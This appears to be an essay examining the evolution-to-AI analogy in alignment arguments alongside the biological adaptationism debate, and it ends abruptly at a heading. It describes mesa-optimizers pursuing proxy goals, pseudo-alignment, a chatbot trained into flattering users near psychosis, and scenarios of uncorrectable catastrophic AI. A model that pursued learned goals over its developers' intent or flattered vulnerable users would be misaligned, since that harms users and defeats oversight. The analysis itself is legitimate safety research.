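# Did Evolution Optimize Humans for Fitness? The Adaptationism Debate and an Argument About AI Alignment

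## The claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness

The evolution argument, common in writing on AI safety, uses the history of the human species to predict how trained AI systems will behave. According to this argument, natural selection optimized human ancestors to spread their genes, but the resulting humans pursue food, sex, friendship and music, and most never think about gene frequencies. An AI system trained towards some target may similarly come to pursue something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the biological premise bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He described ancestral hominids as "optimized very strictly around this one thing and nothing else", referring to their relative reproductive fitness.

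Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over how far organisms can be understood as products of an optimizing process. Adaptationists explain organisms mainly by natural selection, while pluralists hold that chance, history and the way bodies develop also matter. The evolution argument therefore relies on a view of biology that was in dispute long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Selection, fitness and adaptation

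A gene is a stretch of DNA that organisms pass to their offspring. Many genes come in several variants, called alleles. Natural selection is the change in the frequency of heritable variants caused by differences in their effects on survival and reproduction. If carriers of a variant leave, on average, 1 per cent more offspring than everyone else, then in the simplest model the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 per cent each generation. The variant goes from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 460 generations, which for humans is more than ten thousand years. Selection changes frequencies through effects that the variants have already had, so it cannot favour a variant for benefits that would come only later.

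Fitness is expected reproductive success, meaning the average success that a creature with given traits would have in a given environment. Being killed by lightning before it breeds therefore does not lower an animal's fitness. The fitness of a genetic variant is the average success of its carriers. Both kinds of fitness can be measured over one generation or many. Inclusive genetic fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, also counts effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness, with a weight of one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. A variant that makes its carriers help their siblings can thus spread even if the carriers have fewer children of their own as a result.

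An adaptation is a trait that exists because selection favoured one of its effects. A trait is adaptive if it currently increases reproduction, so a taste for sugar can be an adaptation but no longer be adaptive. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, made this distinction central to a dispute over method, and took as his motto the anthropologist John Tooby's remark that the study of adaptiveness draws only metaphors from Darwin. Other traits are by-products (spandrels) of something else that selection favoured, and some variants spread through genetic drift, the random change in frequencies that occurs in any finite population.

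### Training a network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how training sets them. The weights begin as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. After each output, the training program slightly changes every weight according to whether that weight raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer. It repeats this billions of times.

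The usual training method is gradient descent, which computes the direction in which to change all the weights at once to lower a measured error, then adjusts them slightly in that direction. The training objective is the loss or reward that training is meant to improve. It is often a stand-in for what engineers want, such as accuracy. A chapter from the publisher Manning explains that accuracy jumps in whole steps from wrong to right, so a tiny change in the weights gives no usable signal, and engineers substitute a smoother quantity that correlates with accuracy. A learned goal is whatever a trained system or an evolved animal actually pursues. The evolution argument is about the gap between the training objective and the learned goal, with fitness as the objective and human desires as the learned goal.

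### How the argument took shape

Its central idea comes from psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces that field to around 1990, when Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides joined the anthropologist Donald Symons at the University of California. In a 1992 chapter, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". On this view, selection built the mechanisms that now produce behaviour. They were criticizing colleagues who explained each human act as an attempt to raise fitness. Where such a colleague would ask how salting her eggs helps a woman reproduce, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how that mechanism served people who lived when salt was hard to get.

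Alignment writers who borrow Tooby and Cosmides's position tend to leave out two parts of it. First, Tooby and Cosmides were committed adaptationists, who took complex functional organization to be the mark of selection. They thought selection normally produces organisms that execute adaptations, so they were not describing a failure of selection. Second, they suspected that no computational system could hold a goal such as "maximize your fitness." If they were right, the absence of that goal in humans is rather weak evidence about goals that a system can hold.

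Yudkowsky brought the slogan to a wider audience with a 2007 essay called *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. His main example is taste. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and badly needed. Taste buds have stayed the same since, but food has changed, and a scoop of ice cream now holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. He wrote that nobody deliberately trying to maximize inclusive genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Taste buds evolved because generations of ancestors who liked sugar ate apples and had children. Today the same liking may lead people to eat chocolate, gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children.

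The same essay compares taste buds to a screwdriver. The screwdriver's designer meant it for Phillips screws, but that intention is in the designer's head, and the screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Yudkowsky recognized that the comparison is imperfect, since no designer pictured how taste buds would be used, and they come only from "a frozen history of ancestry". The essay does not mention AI, but this difference matters more when people use the idea to reason about engineers, who do have intentions.

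*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied terms for the machine-learning case. Training is a search through possible networks. The process that searches is the base optimizer, and its criterion is the base objective. Sometimes training finds a network that itself searches through possible plans and chooses among them by its own criterion. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion is the mesa-objective. Training picks the weights θ that maximize the expected value of the base objective, O_base(π_θ), where π_θ is the network's policy, its way of acting. The mesa-optimizer picks π_θ to maximize the expected value of the mesa-objective, O_mesa. The base objective scores only the policy, so all mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour during training get the same score.

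Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same rewards. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the trained agent may walk competently to a red object instead of a door. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned because its goal agrees with the base objective on past data but differs from it on new data.

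Their paper also uses evolution as an illustration. "To a first approximation", they write, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Plants only carry out rules that selection has fixed, but human brains search for ways to reach goals, and those goals do not include increasing the frequency of the person's alleles. People who pursue their own goals in new ways can therefore score very badly on fitness. The paper gives the decision not to have children as "a possible example". In a footnote, they warn that the comparison would not survive intense scrutiny and present it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

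Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection might favor brains that pursue proxies over brains that pursue genetic fitness itself. A proxy is something that correlated with the selected effect in past conditions but may not in new ones. Food, company and the avoidance of pain were easy for a brain to track, and in ancestral conditions they correlated with reproduction. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who feels pain can avoid the injury without that calculation, because selection has already favored brains that find such injuries painful. A second reason is that early humans had no way to discover DNA from what they saw and heard, so a brain that aimed at genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of DNA, and that model would have had to fit in the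 genome. Hubinger and colleagues expect machine learning to differ here, because training sets the weights directly.

By 2022 the illustration had become a main piece of evidence. In point 16 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that training a system heavily on an exact loss function does not make that function the system's internal goal. "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", he wrote, describing this as the outcome "in the only case we know about". He thought this point was enough to rule out any plan that relies on giving a system a simple concept as its goal by training it hard on that concept.

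In point 15, Yudkowsky argued that humans broke with fitness late and quickly, not at the start of farming, which he placed some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. The break came with contraception, advanced technology, more self-reflection and the growing influence of culture, and it happened much too fast for selection to respond. He expected readers to object that gradient descent works differently, for instance because it has "less of an information bottleneck". He replied that such readers put other considerations ahead of the single case in which an outer optimization process did produce general intelligence.

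In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, called the comparison "the central analogy" for what he expects at a "sharp left turn", the stage at which a system becomes competent far outside the conditions of its training. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, not for the sake of fitness, which they could not reason about. Their human descendants can reason about fitness but did not make it their goal. "Instead, they invent condoms", and they resist anyone who would take away good food and have them calculate their fitness by hand.

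Soares expects skill to spread to new situations even when goals do not. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training pushes systems towards general competence, and he sees no comparable push towards the goals that developers want. *AGI Ruin* makes a similar argument that a false belief leads to failed predictions, which training then corrects, whereas a goal that merely coincides with the objective on the training examples leads to no failure there. Soares says that in his forecast he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it", and he accepts that good behaviour from weaker systems would do little to change his mind.

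The fullest popular version of this claim is in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page in the book's online supplement, begins with squirrels. Many ancestral squirrels starved before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations their descendants came to hoard compulsively. The squirrels hoard "because they want to hoard nuts", perhaps without knowing that the nuts will be food later. They are also not good at it, since the few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention found that squirrels left more than 70 per cent of what they hid unrecovered.

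A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, and it might choose better hiding places than one that acts on an urge. But it would need to understand winter, food, mating and the links between them, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before such a brain could evolve. Mutation and selection could produce an urge to store nuts sooner.

For people to want nutrition itself, selection would have had to find genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of which flavours indicate healthy food, and for a link between that knowledge and appetite. Genes that tied the taste of sugar to an existing reward system were much easier to find. Flavour correlated with nutrition and nutrition with fitness, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call human desires "brittle proxies of proxies". They acknowledge in a footnote that selection is neither simple nor unified,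 and that knowledge about nutrition sometimes overrides a craving. They argue that AI developers resemble natural selection rather than an engineer, because they reinforce behaviour without knowing what inside the system produces it. Their example is a chatbot that was rewarded for flattery in training and still has something like a drive to flatter its users, which becomes dangerous when a user is close to psychosis.

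### The premises

Taken together, these writings yield an argument in four steps:

1. Natural selection had a target: it optimized human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue that target.
3. Training by gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that produced the mismatch.
4. So trained AI systems will not pursue the target of their training.

Whether humans pursue fitness depends on whether "pursue" refers to their aims or their results. When Yudkowsky writes that people do not explicitly pursue fitness, he is describing what they have in mind, whereas condoms and small families are evidence about how many children they have. A couple with eight children may never have heard of a gene, and a man who cares a great deal about his bloodline may die childless. Showing that humans lack the goal therefore takes evidence from psychology, while showing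 that they do badly by the measure takes birth rates and a choice of time span. The squirrel shows that the first claim does not imply the second, since it has a proxy for a goal and, as far as anyone knows, still does well enough by fitness.

The word "target" also changes meaning between the two cases. Selection has at most a criterion, since no one intended anything. A company that trains an AI system has both a training objective and intentions, which the objective may fail to capture. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the objective and the developers' intentions the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. If the human case parallels either problem, it parallels the inner one. The flattering chatbot is harder to classify. If training rewarded users' approval, a chatbot that seeks approval has learned the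 training objective rather well, and the fault lies in the choice of objective.

The premise that training resembles selection requires only three similarities, judging by the reasons these authors give: a process that scores behaviour but not motives, conditions in which pursuing some easier proxy scores about as well as pursuing the real target, and a later change in those conditions. A critic has to show that AI training lacks one of these or has another feature that prevents the mismatch.

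### Three conclusions of unequal strength

The step from premises to conclusion hides another ambiguity, because writers use the argument to support at least three different claims about AI.

The most modest claim drawn from the comparison with evolution is that an outer process can favour creatures for one effect and produce minds that aim at another. One real case is enough to establish this, so it hardly matters how similar gradient descent is to natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues used the comparison in roughly this way when they called it, to some extent, an existence proof. A single case doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

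Yudkowsky and Soares also make a bolder claim, that learned goals are hard to predict even for someone who knows the training process well. They imagine aliens who have worked out that human taste buds evolved to find fat, sugar and salt. They argue that the aliens would have as much reason to predict a craving for bear fat with honey and salt flakes as a craving for ice cream. Their book's other examples include sucralose, which satisfies a sweet tooth but contains no energy, and the peacock's tail. The tail makes a peacock easier to catch but attracts mates, so unlike the taste for sucralose, it is a surprising product of selection rather than a departure from fitness.

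The chapter concludes more than that trained preferences will be surprising. In its critique of the book, the AI company Mechanize quotes the chapter's conclusion that these preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The critique circulates in a copy with a reader's comments, S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Being unable to predict the preferences does not imply that they are unlikely to be aligned with ours. A forecaster can be unable to name the dish that people will like best and still be confident that it will be edible.

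The strongest conclusion is that the mismatch will be catastrophic once capability jumps. This requires three things beyond the mismatch itself. Competence must spread to new domains while good behaviour does not, this must happen fast enough, or at a high enough level of power, that people cannot correct the system afterwards, and whatever the system wants must be incompatible with human survival. Human evolution can provide evidence for the first condition, and perhaps for the speed in the second. Soares points out that humans suddenly outdid all other animals in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But no overseer was watching the apes for signs of trouble, able to change the training.

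### Where the critics aim

The premise that selection had a target was the first part of the argument to be criticized, and the early criticism had nothing to do with AI. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized adaptationists for habitually treating every trait as a solution produced by selection. Doubts about whether selection maximizes any quantity bear on the same premise. So does evidence that drift makes selection less precise in finite populations and that developmental constraints limit the variants available to it. By-products also complicate the inference from human desires. If selection never favoured a love of music for any of its effects, that love is not a proxy for fitness that later stopped tracking it.

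Other critics deny that humans have abandoned natural selection's target. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, Katja Grace remarks that humans look "weirdly aligned with natural selection", more than she could easily account for. Part of her case broadens the target. She suggests that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to go on existing, and that genes are only one material it works on. A plainer objection is that humans are far more numerous than any other ape. How strong that objection is depends on fertility data and the time span considered.

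Most replies from people who work on AI question how closely training resembles natural selection. Mechanize argues that selection can reach a brain only through the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network, so training is more like learning within a single human life. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, which Mechanize considers a case of getting what you train for. Another critic, in *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, proposes a comparison that, unlike natural selection, includes a person with a purpose. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, quotes point 16 of *AGI Ruin* in a list of passages that he rejects. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ greatly, but they think the difference makes the outlook worse. *Deep Differences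 Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, argues that a small genome favoured simple solutions such as real friendliness, and that gradient descent has less need of them because it has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns.

Some objections dispute the argument's conclusions rather than its premises. The *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputes that evolved preferences are unpredictable, arguing that virtually all organisms have "extremely normal preferences" and that people who like ice cream do not like jet fuel. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes the predicted jump in AI capability. He argues that human capability leapt when people became able to pass substantial knowledge on to their successors, after a long history in which what each brain learned was lost when it died. Developers already put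 their computing power into training single large models, so he sees no similar bottleneck for AI to overcome. Mechanize adds that there is a wide range of capability between a powerless system and one that could take over the world, and expects developers to find and fix faults while systems are in that range.

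## Gould and Lewontin's critique of adaptationism and the replies to it

The best-known attack on the idea that selection optimizes organisms is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and his colleague, the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists in England and the United States had for forty years put their faith in natural selection "as an optimizing agent". They accepted that selection happens. Gould recalled in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he was arguing against the notion that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms.

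### The 1979 paper

The paper opens with the great dome of St Mark's Basilica (San Marco) in Venice, which rests on four round arches set in a square. Wherever two arches meet, they leave a tapering, roughly triangular space beneath the dome, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each spandrel has a mosaic of an evangelist above a man who represents one of four biblical rivers and pours water into the narrowing corner. The builders wanted a dome on arches, which produced the triangles, and the artists then designed mosaics to fit them. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect wanted four triangles for four evangelists and planned the arches around them. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the same kind of mistake, and compared them to Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles.

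In Gould and Lewontin's account, adaptationists work in two steps. First, they split the organism into traits and propose, for each, a job that selection designed it to do as well as possible. Then, if a trait does its job badly, they attribute the shortfall to a trade-off, meaning that the organism could not improve this trait without making another worse. They thus treat imperfection, which might have counted as evidence against optimization, as a result of optimizing the whole body. Trade-offs do exist, and biologists can measure them, so the criticism applies when someone invokes a trade-off without measuring it.

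Gould and Lewontin list four habits that protect this method from failure. First, when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists look for another. For example, they explained horns and antlers as weapons against predators, then as equipment for contests between males. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer explanation might be right, but they wondered why biologists so seldom responded to a failure by asking whether a part was *for* anything. Second, if biologists cannot find a replacement, they assume that one exists. Two researchers expected genetic variation in deep-sea animals to follow the stability of the environment. They found no correlation and concluded that different groups of animals must have different adaptive strategies.

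Another habit is to blame the lack of an adaptive explanation on ignorance of how the organism lives. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, held that colour differences between neighbouring land snails are adaptive and that the snails' surroundings must differ in ways nobody had noticed. Biologists also tend to look at a part's present use and neglect its history. According to a museum label in Boston, *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help itself up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin reply that this is possible, but that its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of the growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

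Their most detailed case concerns jealousy in birds. In 1976 David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were out foraging. He then counted each returning male's aggressive approaches to the model and to his mate. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. Before the eggs were laid, the males attacked the model often and their mates a fair amount. Afterwards they attacked the model less and their mates hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a rival can father the chicks only before the eggs are laid, so selection would favour males who are jealous early and relaxed later.

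Alternatively, each male may simply have recognized the stuffed bird as harmless on the second visit because he had already seen it on the first. Barash could have tested this by showing the bird for the first time to males whose mates had already laid eggs, but he did not.

Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1978 with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and added a stuffed female. They never saw a male attack his mate after inspecting the model, at any stage of nesting. The females were more violent, and one flew off with the stuffed female's head. Morton and colleagues suggested that replacement mates are scarcer among eastern bluebirds, so a male who drove his mate away might not find another, and that both sets of results therefore fitted evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if no careful study can contradict it. The suggestion about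 scarce mates could be tested by counting the unmated females in both species, and Gould and Lewontin objected that Morton and colleagues felt free to stop without testing it.

They wanted biologists to weigh adaptive explanations against rivals from the start, and offered five:

1. Neither selection nor adaptation is at work, and a variant spreads by genetic drift.
2. Selection acts on some other part of the body, and the trait changes as a consequence.
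3. Selection and adaptation come apart, as when a mutation for laying twice as many eggs spreads although the food supply supports no more adults than before.
4. Selection produces adaptations but does not explain the differences between them, because several solutions work equally well.
5. Selection finds a use for a part that already existed for other reasons, as the mosaic artists did.

### Architecture, rhetoric and method

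In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged the paper's opening example. He pointed out that builders can support a dome over a square in other ways, for instance on squinches, which are small arches that span the corners. He argued that the builders of San Marco chose smooth curved triangles because they wanted surfaces for mosaics, which would make the triangles adaptations after all.

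Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)*, relates how Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, answered both sides. Dennett's alternative, squinches, would have worked only for much smaller domes. But the triangles, properly called pendentives, carry the dome's load down to the columns, so they aren't just leftover space. Gould, in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that he and Lewontin had meant the number and shape of the spaces. Anyone who sets a dome on four arches gets four rough triangles, whatever weight they bear. This reply keeps the example valid, but it makes the same masonry a by-product under one description and a working part under another. Biologists face the same difficulty when they decide what counts as a trait.

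The biologist David Queller objected to the paper's style in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (1995), which parodied Gould and Lewontin's puns and insinuations to show that colourful writing can mislead as well as inform. He also described their paper as part of a politically motivated campaign against sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* rejects that history as too narrow. It traces the dispute to the nineteenth century and says both sides were well developed by around 1930, when the geneticist Ronald Fisher attributed evolution almost entirely to selection and Sewall Wright attributed it to selection together with other causes.

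Queller's better point is that Gould and Lewontin wrote when adaptive hypotheses were accumulating faster than anyone could test them. George Williams had discredited loose appeals to the good of the group in 1966, and biologists then knew to look for benefits to individuals and their relatives. An untested hypothesis can still be testable, and Queller thought many of these had since held up. He conceded that the charge against adaptationists contained some truth and that biologists had begun to pay more attention to non-adaptive explanations. But he noted that many papers that cite Gould and Lewontin mention these alternatives, explain why they fail in the case at hand, and settle on an adaptive explanation.

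The influential evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defended the method in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (Mayr 1983), treating the search for a new function after a proposed one fails as ordinary science. He argued that biologists should try selective explanations first and turn to chance only for what remains, because nobody can prove directly that a trait arose by chance. This rule is weak because the search usually ends once someone finds a plausible function, before anyone considers chance. Mayr also called the five alternatives "legitimate forms" of the adaptationist programme, since they ultimately depend on selection. Selection does play a part in most of them, but if it reshaped the human jaw and a chin appeared as a result, the chin itself need not ever have been useful.

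Parker and Maynard Smith (1990), in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*, defended models that calculate the best option open to an organism. Parker, for example, modelled how long a male dung fly should mate with a female. The longer he mates, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds less and delays his search for the next female. Parker calculated from measurements of both effects that males should stop after about 41 minutes, but real males stop after about 36. Parker and Maynard Smith treat a gap like this as a sign that researchers have misjudged some drawback or constraint. They assume that selection has pushed the fly towards an optimum and use the model to understand the fly.

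This is harmless as a working method, provided that nobody later cites the improved models as evidence that selection optimizes. Potochnik's *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) accordingly argues that such models can keep their place in biology whether or not adaptationism is true. But Parker and Maynard Smith also made a claim about nature, that genetic obstacles to an optimum tend not to last because new mutations eventually get round them. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this requires the right mutations to arise in time and the environment to stay stable meanwhile, and that nobody yet knows how often both conditions hold.

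### Three kinds of adaptationism

Much of this debate mixes claims about nature with advice about research. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) separated them. Empirical adaptationism is the view that selection is powerful, ubiquitous and subject to few constraints, so that a biologist can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the big question in biology and that selection is the big answer. Methodological adaptationism is the advice to begin studying any organism by looking for adaptation and good design.

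Each kind of adaptationism can be true without the others. A biologist might believe that adaptations are rare and still find them the only traits worth explaining. Another might think they are common but prefer to start with an organism's ancestry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most adaptationists accept all three views, while Mayr accepted the explanatory and methodological ones and rejected the empirical one. Evidence against one kind may therefore not count against the others. The bluebird story, for example, counts against a method but reveals very little about how many traits selection has shaped.

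### Testing the empirical claim

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, tried to make the empirical version testable. They distinguished three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution (U, for "ubiquitous"), that selection was an important cause (I, for "important"), and that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning fitter than the alternatives available to the population (O, for "optimal"). They define empirical adaptationism as the claim that O holds for most traits above the molecular level.

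To test O for a trait, a researcher builds two models. The "censored" model includes only selection, while the "uncensored" model adds other influences such as drift, migration or genetic constraints. Selection is a sufficient explanation if the censored model's numerical predictions are accurate, it fits individuals across the population equally well, and adding the other influences doesn't make it significantly more accurate. For the dung flies, a researcher would check whether some other factor accounts for the missing five minutes. Repeating the test over many traits would show how often selection is sufficient. When Orzack and Sober searched the literature, they found only four analyses that contained the necessary assessments.

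Godfrey-Smith worried about the comparison because a model with more factors usually fits the data better, even when the extra factors are only fitting noise. Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected to using optimality models because whether a trait is optimal is a separate question from whether selection was important in its history.

Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, doubts that anyone can test the general thesis. In one version, selection is the *most* important cause of most traits. Testing this requires a way to compare causes, and Zhang describes cases where no such comparison makes sense. If a gene has a helpful effect that outweighs a harmful one, selection spreads the gene and the harmful trait with it. The harmful trait would not have spread without selection, but selection would have removed it if it had not been genetically linked to the helpful one. It makes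 no sense to ask whether selection or the link contributed more, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a field's area is due more to its length or its width.

Another case comes from Wright's theory of divided populations. Drift carries a small group through intermediate forms that are all less fit, selection then makes the group fitter, and migrants spread the result. In a third case, drift eliminates the fittest of three variants while it is still rare, and selection spreads the second fittest until every member of the population has it. Zhang argues that such cases are widespread, partly because drift eliminates most new beneficial mutations.

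The other version of the thesis, which includes Orzack and Sober's definition, makes selection the *only* important cause of most traits. Zhang accepts that their procedure makes sense for a single trait but objects to tallying results across traits. Models of different traits cover different spans of time, so it is unclear what their results show together. A tally also needs a representative sample of traits, and nobody knows what the full set would be. DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023) develop this second objection in *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*. Most traits will be adaptations by definition if biologists count only the features that selection has acted on, but the list has no end if they count every feature that selection could act on. It would include even a patch of fly wing less than 0.2 millimetres across, because artificial selection changed the shape of such a patch in one experiment,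 largely without altering the rest of the wing.

These objections count strongly against claims about "most traits" but only weakly against claims about a particular trait. Zhang's third case even shows how a claim about one trait can be precise. A selection-only model predicts the wrong winner when it includes all three variants, but the right one when it includes only the two survivors.

Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism* builds a broader argument on that kind of contrast. The question "why did this trait evolve?" contains many narrower ones. Selection may fully explain why the trait evolved rather than the other variants that were present. But a selection-only model cannot explain why it evolved rather than some form that never appeared, because the model leaves such forms out. Anyone who moves from "selection explains why this variant won" to "selection explains the trait" has decided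 that the first question matters most, and in Novick's view that decision is explanatory adaptationism.

Novick makes the same argument about the methodological version. Looking for adaptations first may be a good way to find them, but it is the best way to begin all evolutionary research only if finding adaptations is the main aim. Mayr's reply to Gould and Lewontin fits this diagnosis. He could count their alternatives as part of his own programme because, once selection appeared in an explanation, everything else in it seemed secondary to him. Novick concludes that every adaptationist is ultimately an explanatory one and, having argued elsewhere that the explanatory version is indefensible, recommends giving up all three versions.

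Novick openly compares the argument to the "No True Scotsman" move, in which someone defends a generalization by refusing to count the exceptions. Novick does not count a claim as adaptationism if a biologist who gives priority to the rules of bodily form could accept it. That is a reasonable way to understand the historical quarrel, but it gives no reason to reject modest claims, such as the claim that selection was an important cause of a particular trait. A reader who cares little about the label can go on using them.

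### Which kind the evolution argument needs

The evolution argument doesn't need explanatory adaptationism. People would use condoms even if the central problem of biology were how species are related. The argument also doesn't need methodological adaptationism as a premise, though alignment writers use the method freely. Their accounts of why squirrels hoard food and why people like sugar are adaptive explanations of the kind Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to test against alternative explanations.

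Some human motives, such as avoiding pain, would probably pass such a test. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves repeatedly and often badly, and other mammals also avoid pain, so feeling pain very likely helped our ancestors too. A trait's present usefulness does not prove that it evolved for that use, but in this case it's hard to think of another explanation that fits the evidence as well. It is much less clear that a taste for music or stories would pass.

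The argument requires an empirical claim of moderate strength. On Orzack and Sober's scale, U is too weak, because selection played some role in the evolution of almost every trait, including the chin. The argument requires that I hold for a few motives, such as hunger, sexual desire and the avoidance of pain, and that selection favoured them for their effects on reproduction. Otherwise there would be no selected effect for people to depart from. Zhang's objections to the general thesis do not apply to this claim, because it concerns only a few traits and does not rank selection above every other cause.

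The argument does not depend on O. It is compatible with local optimality, since a liking for sugar could have been the best variant available 50,000 years ago and still lead people to eat chocolate now. The stronger claim that selection overcomes all constraints and produces the best motives imaginable would count against the argument. Even ancestral conditions varied, and a person who wanted descendants and could work out how to get them in any surroundings would have had an advantage over one guided by fixed tastes, so unconstrained selection should have produced that person. Yudkowsky and Soares say this did not happen because genes for a sweet tooth were easier to find. Their explanation, like a pluralist's, appeals to limits on the available variants.

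This makes it odd that Yudkowsky describes our ancestors as "optimized very strictly" for reproductive fitness. The strictness matters to his argument because a mismatch that arose under strict optimization would be better evidence that training on an exact loss function will fail too. Claim I is enough to show that a mismatch can happen, but it gives weaker support for this conclusion about training. If selection on human motives was imprecise, or had few variants to choose from, those limits may explain people's indifference to their genetic fitness, and a training process without such limits might come closer to its target.

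## Whether natural selection maximizes fitness

Selection can be an important cause of hunger or pain without having a target. In the evolution argument, however, fitness corresponds to a training objective. That comparison is exact only if selection reliably increases fitness, as it does in the simplest cases.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Suppose a population of microbes contains equal numbers of two variants. Carriers of one leave 3 offspring each and carriers of the other leave 4, whatever the rest of the population does, so mean fitness is 3.5. A hundred of each leave 300 and 400 offspring, so the fitter variant now makes up four sevenths of the population, and mean fitness rises to about 3.57. After seven generations, the fitter variant makes up about 88 per cent of the population.

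The increase in mean fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by the old mean. Selection multiplies each variant's share by its fitness divided by the old mean, so the new mean is the average of the squared fitnesses divided by the old mean. Subtracting the old mean from this gives the increase. Here each variant's fitness is 0.5 from the mean of 3.5, so the variance is 0.25 and the increase is about 0.07. Variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls in this model. It stops rising at 4, when the weaker variant is gone and no variance remains.

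Ronald Fisher published a far more general result in 1930, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Sexual organisms complicate the calculation because parents pass on genes, not whole combinations of genes. Fisher therefore defined the average effect of an allele, which is roughly the average change in fitness from swapping one copy of the alternative allele for it in existing individuals. The sum of the average effects of an individual's genes predicts its fitness, and the variance of these predictions is the additive genetic variance. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013) paraphrases the theorem as saying that this variance equals the part of the increase in mean fitness that comes solely from selection changing allele frequencies. If generations are separate, that part of the increase equals the variance divided by mean fitness, as with the microbes.

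For about forty years, most biologists overlooked that Fisher's theorem describes only *part* of the increase in mean fitness. In *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, Frank (2011) traces the mistake largely to Sewall Wright, Fisher's long-standing opponent. Wright pictured evolution as movement over an adaptive landscape, where each location is a set of allele frequencies and the height is the population's mean fitness. He used Fisher's theorem to describe how selection pushes a population uphill. Fisher objected that selection acts on individuals and that the average condition of the species does not govern it. He constructed an example in which mean fitness falls.

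In 1972 George Price worked out what Fisher had meant, and Warren Ewens gave a full proof in 1989. Write W(g, E) for the mean fitness of a population with gene frequencies g in environment E, and let primes mark the next generation. The total change in mean fitness is then

[W(g′, E) − W(g, E)] + [W(g′, E′) − W(g′, E)].

Fisher's theorem covers only the first bracket, in which gene frequencies change while the environment stays the same. He called the second bracket the deterioration of the environment. His "environment" included rivals of the same species and the other genes an allele occurs with, as well as weather and predators. Fisher expected the two brackets to cancel almost exactly over time, because a species that kept growing would overrun the world and one that kept shrinking would die out.

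### Variants that win and leave everyone worse off

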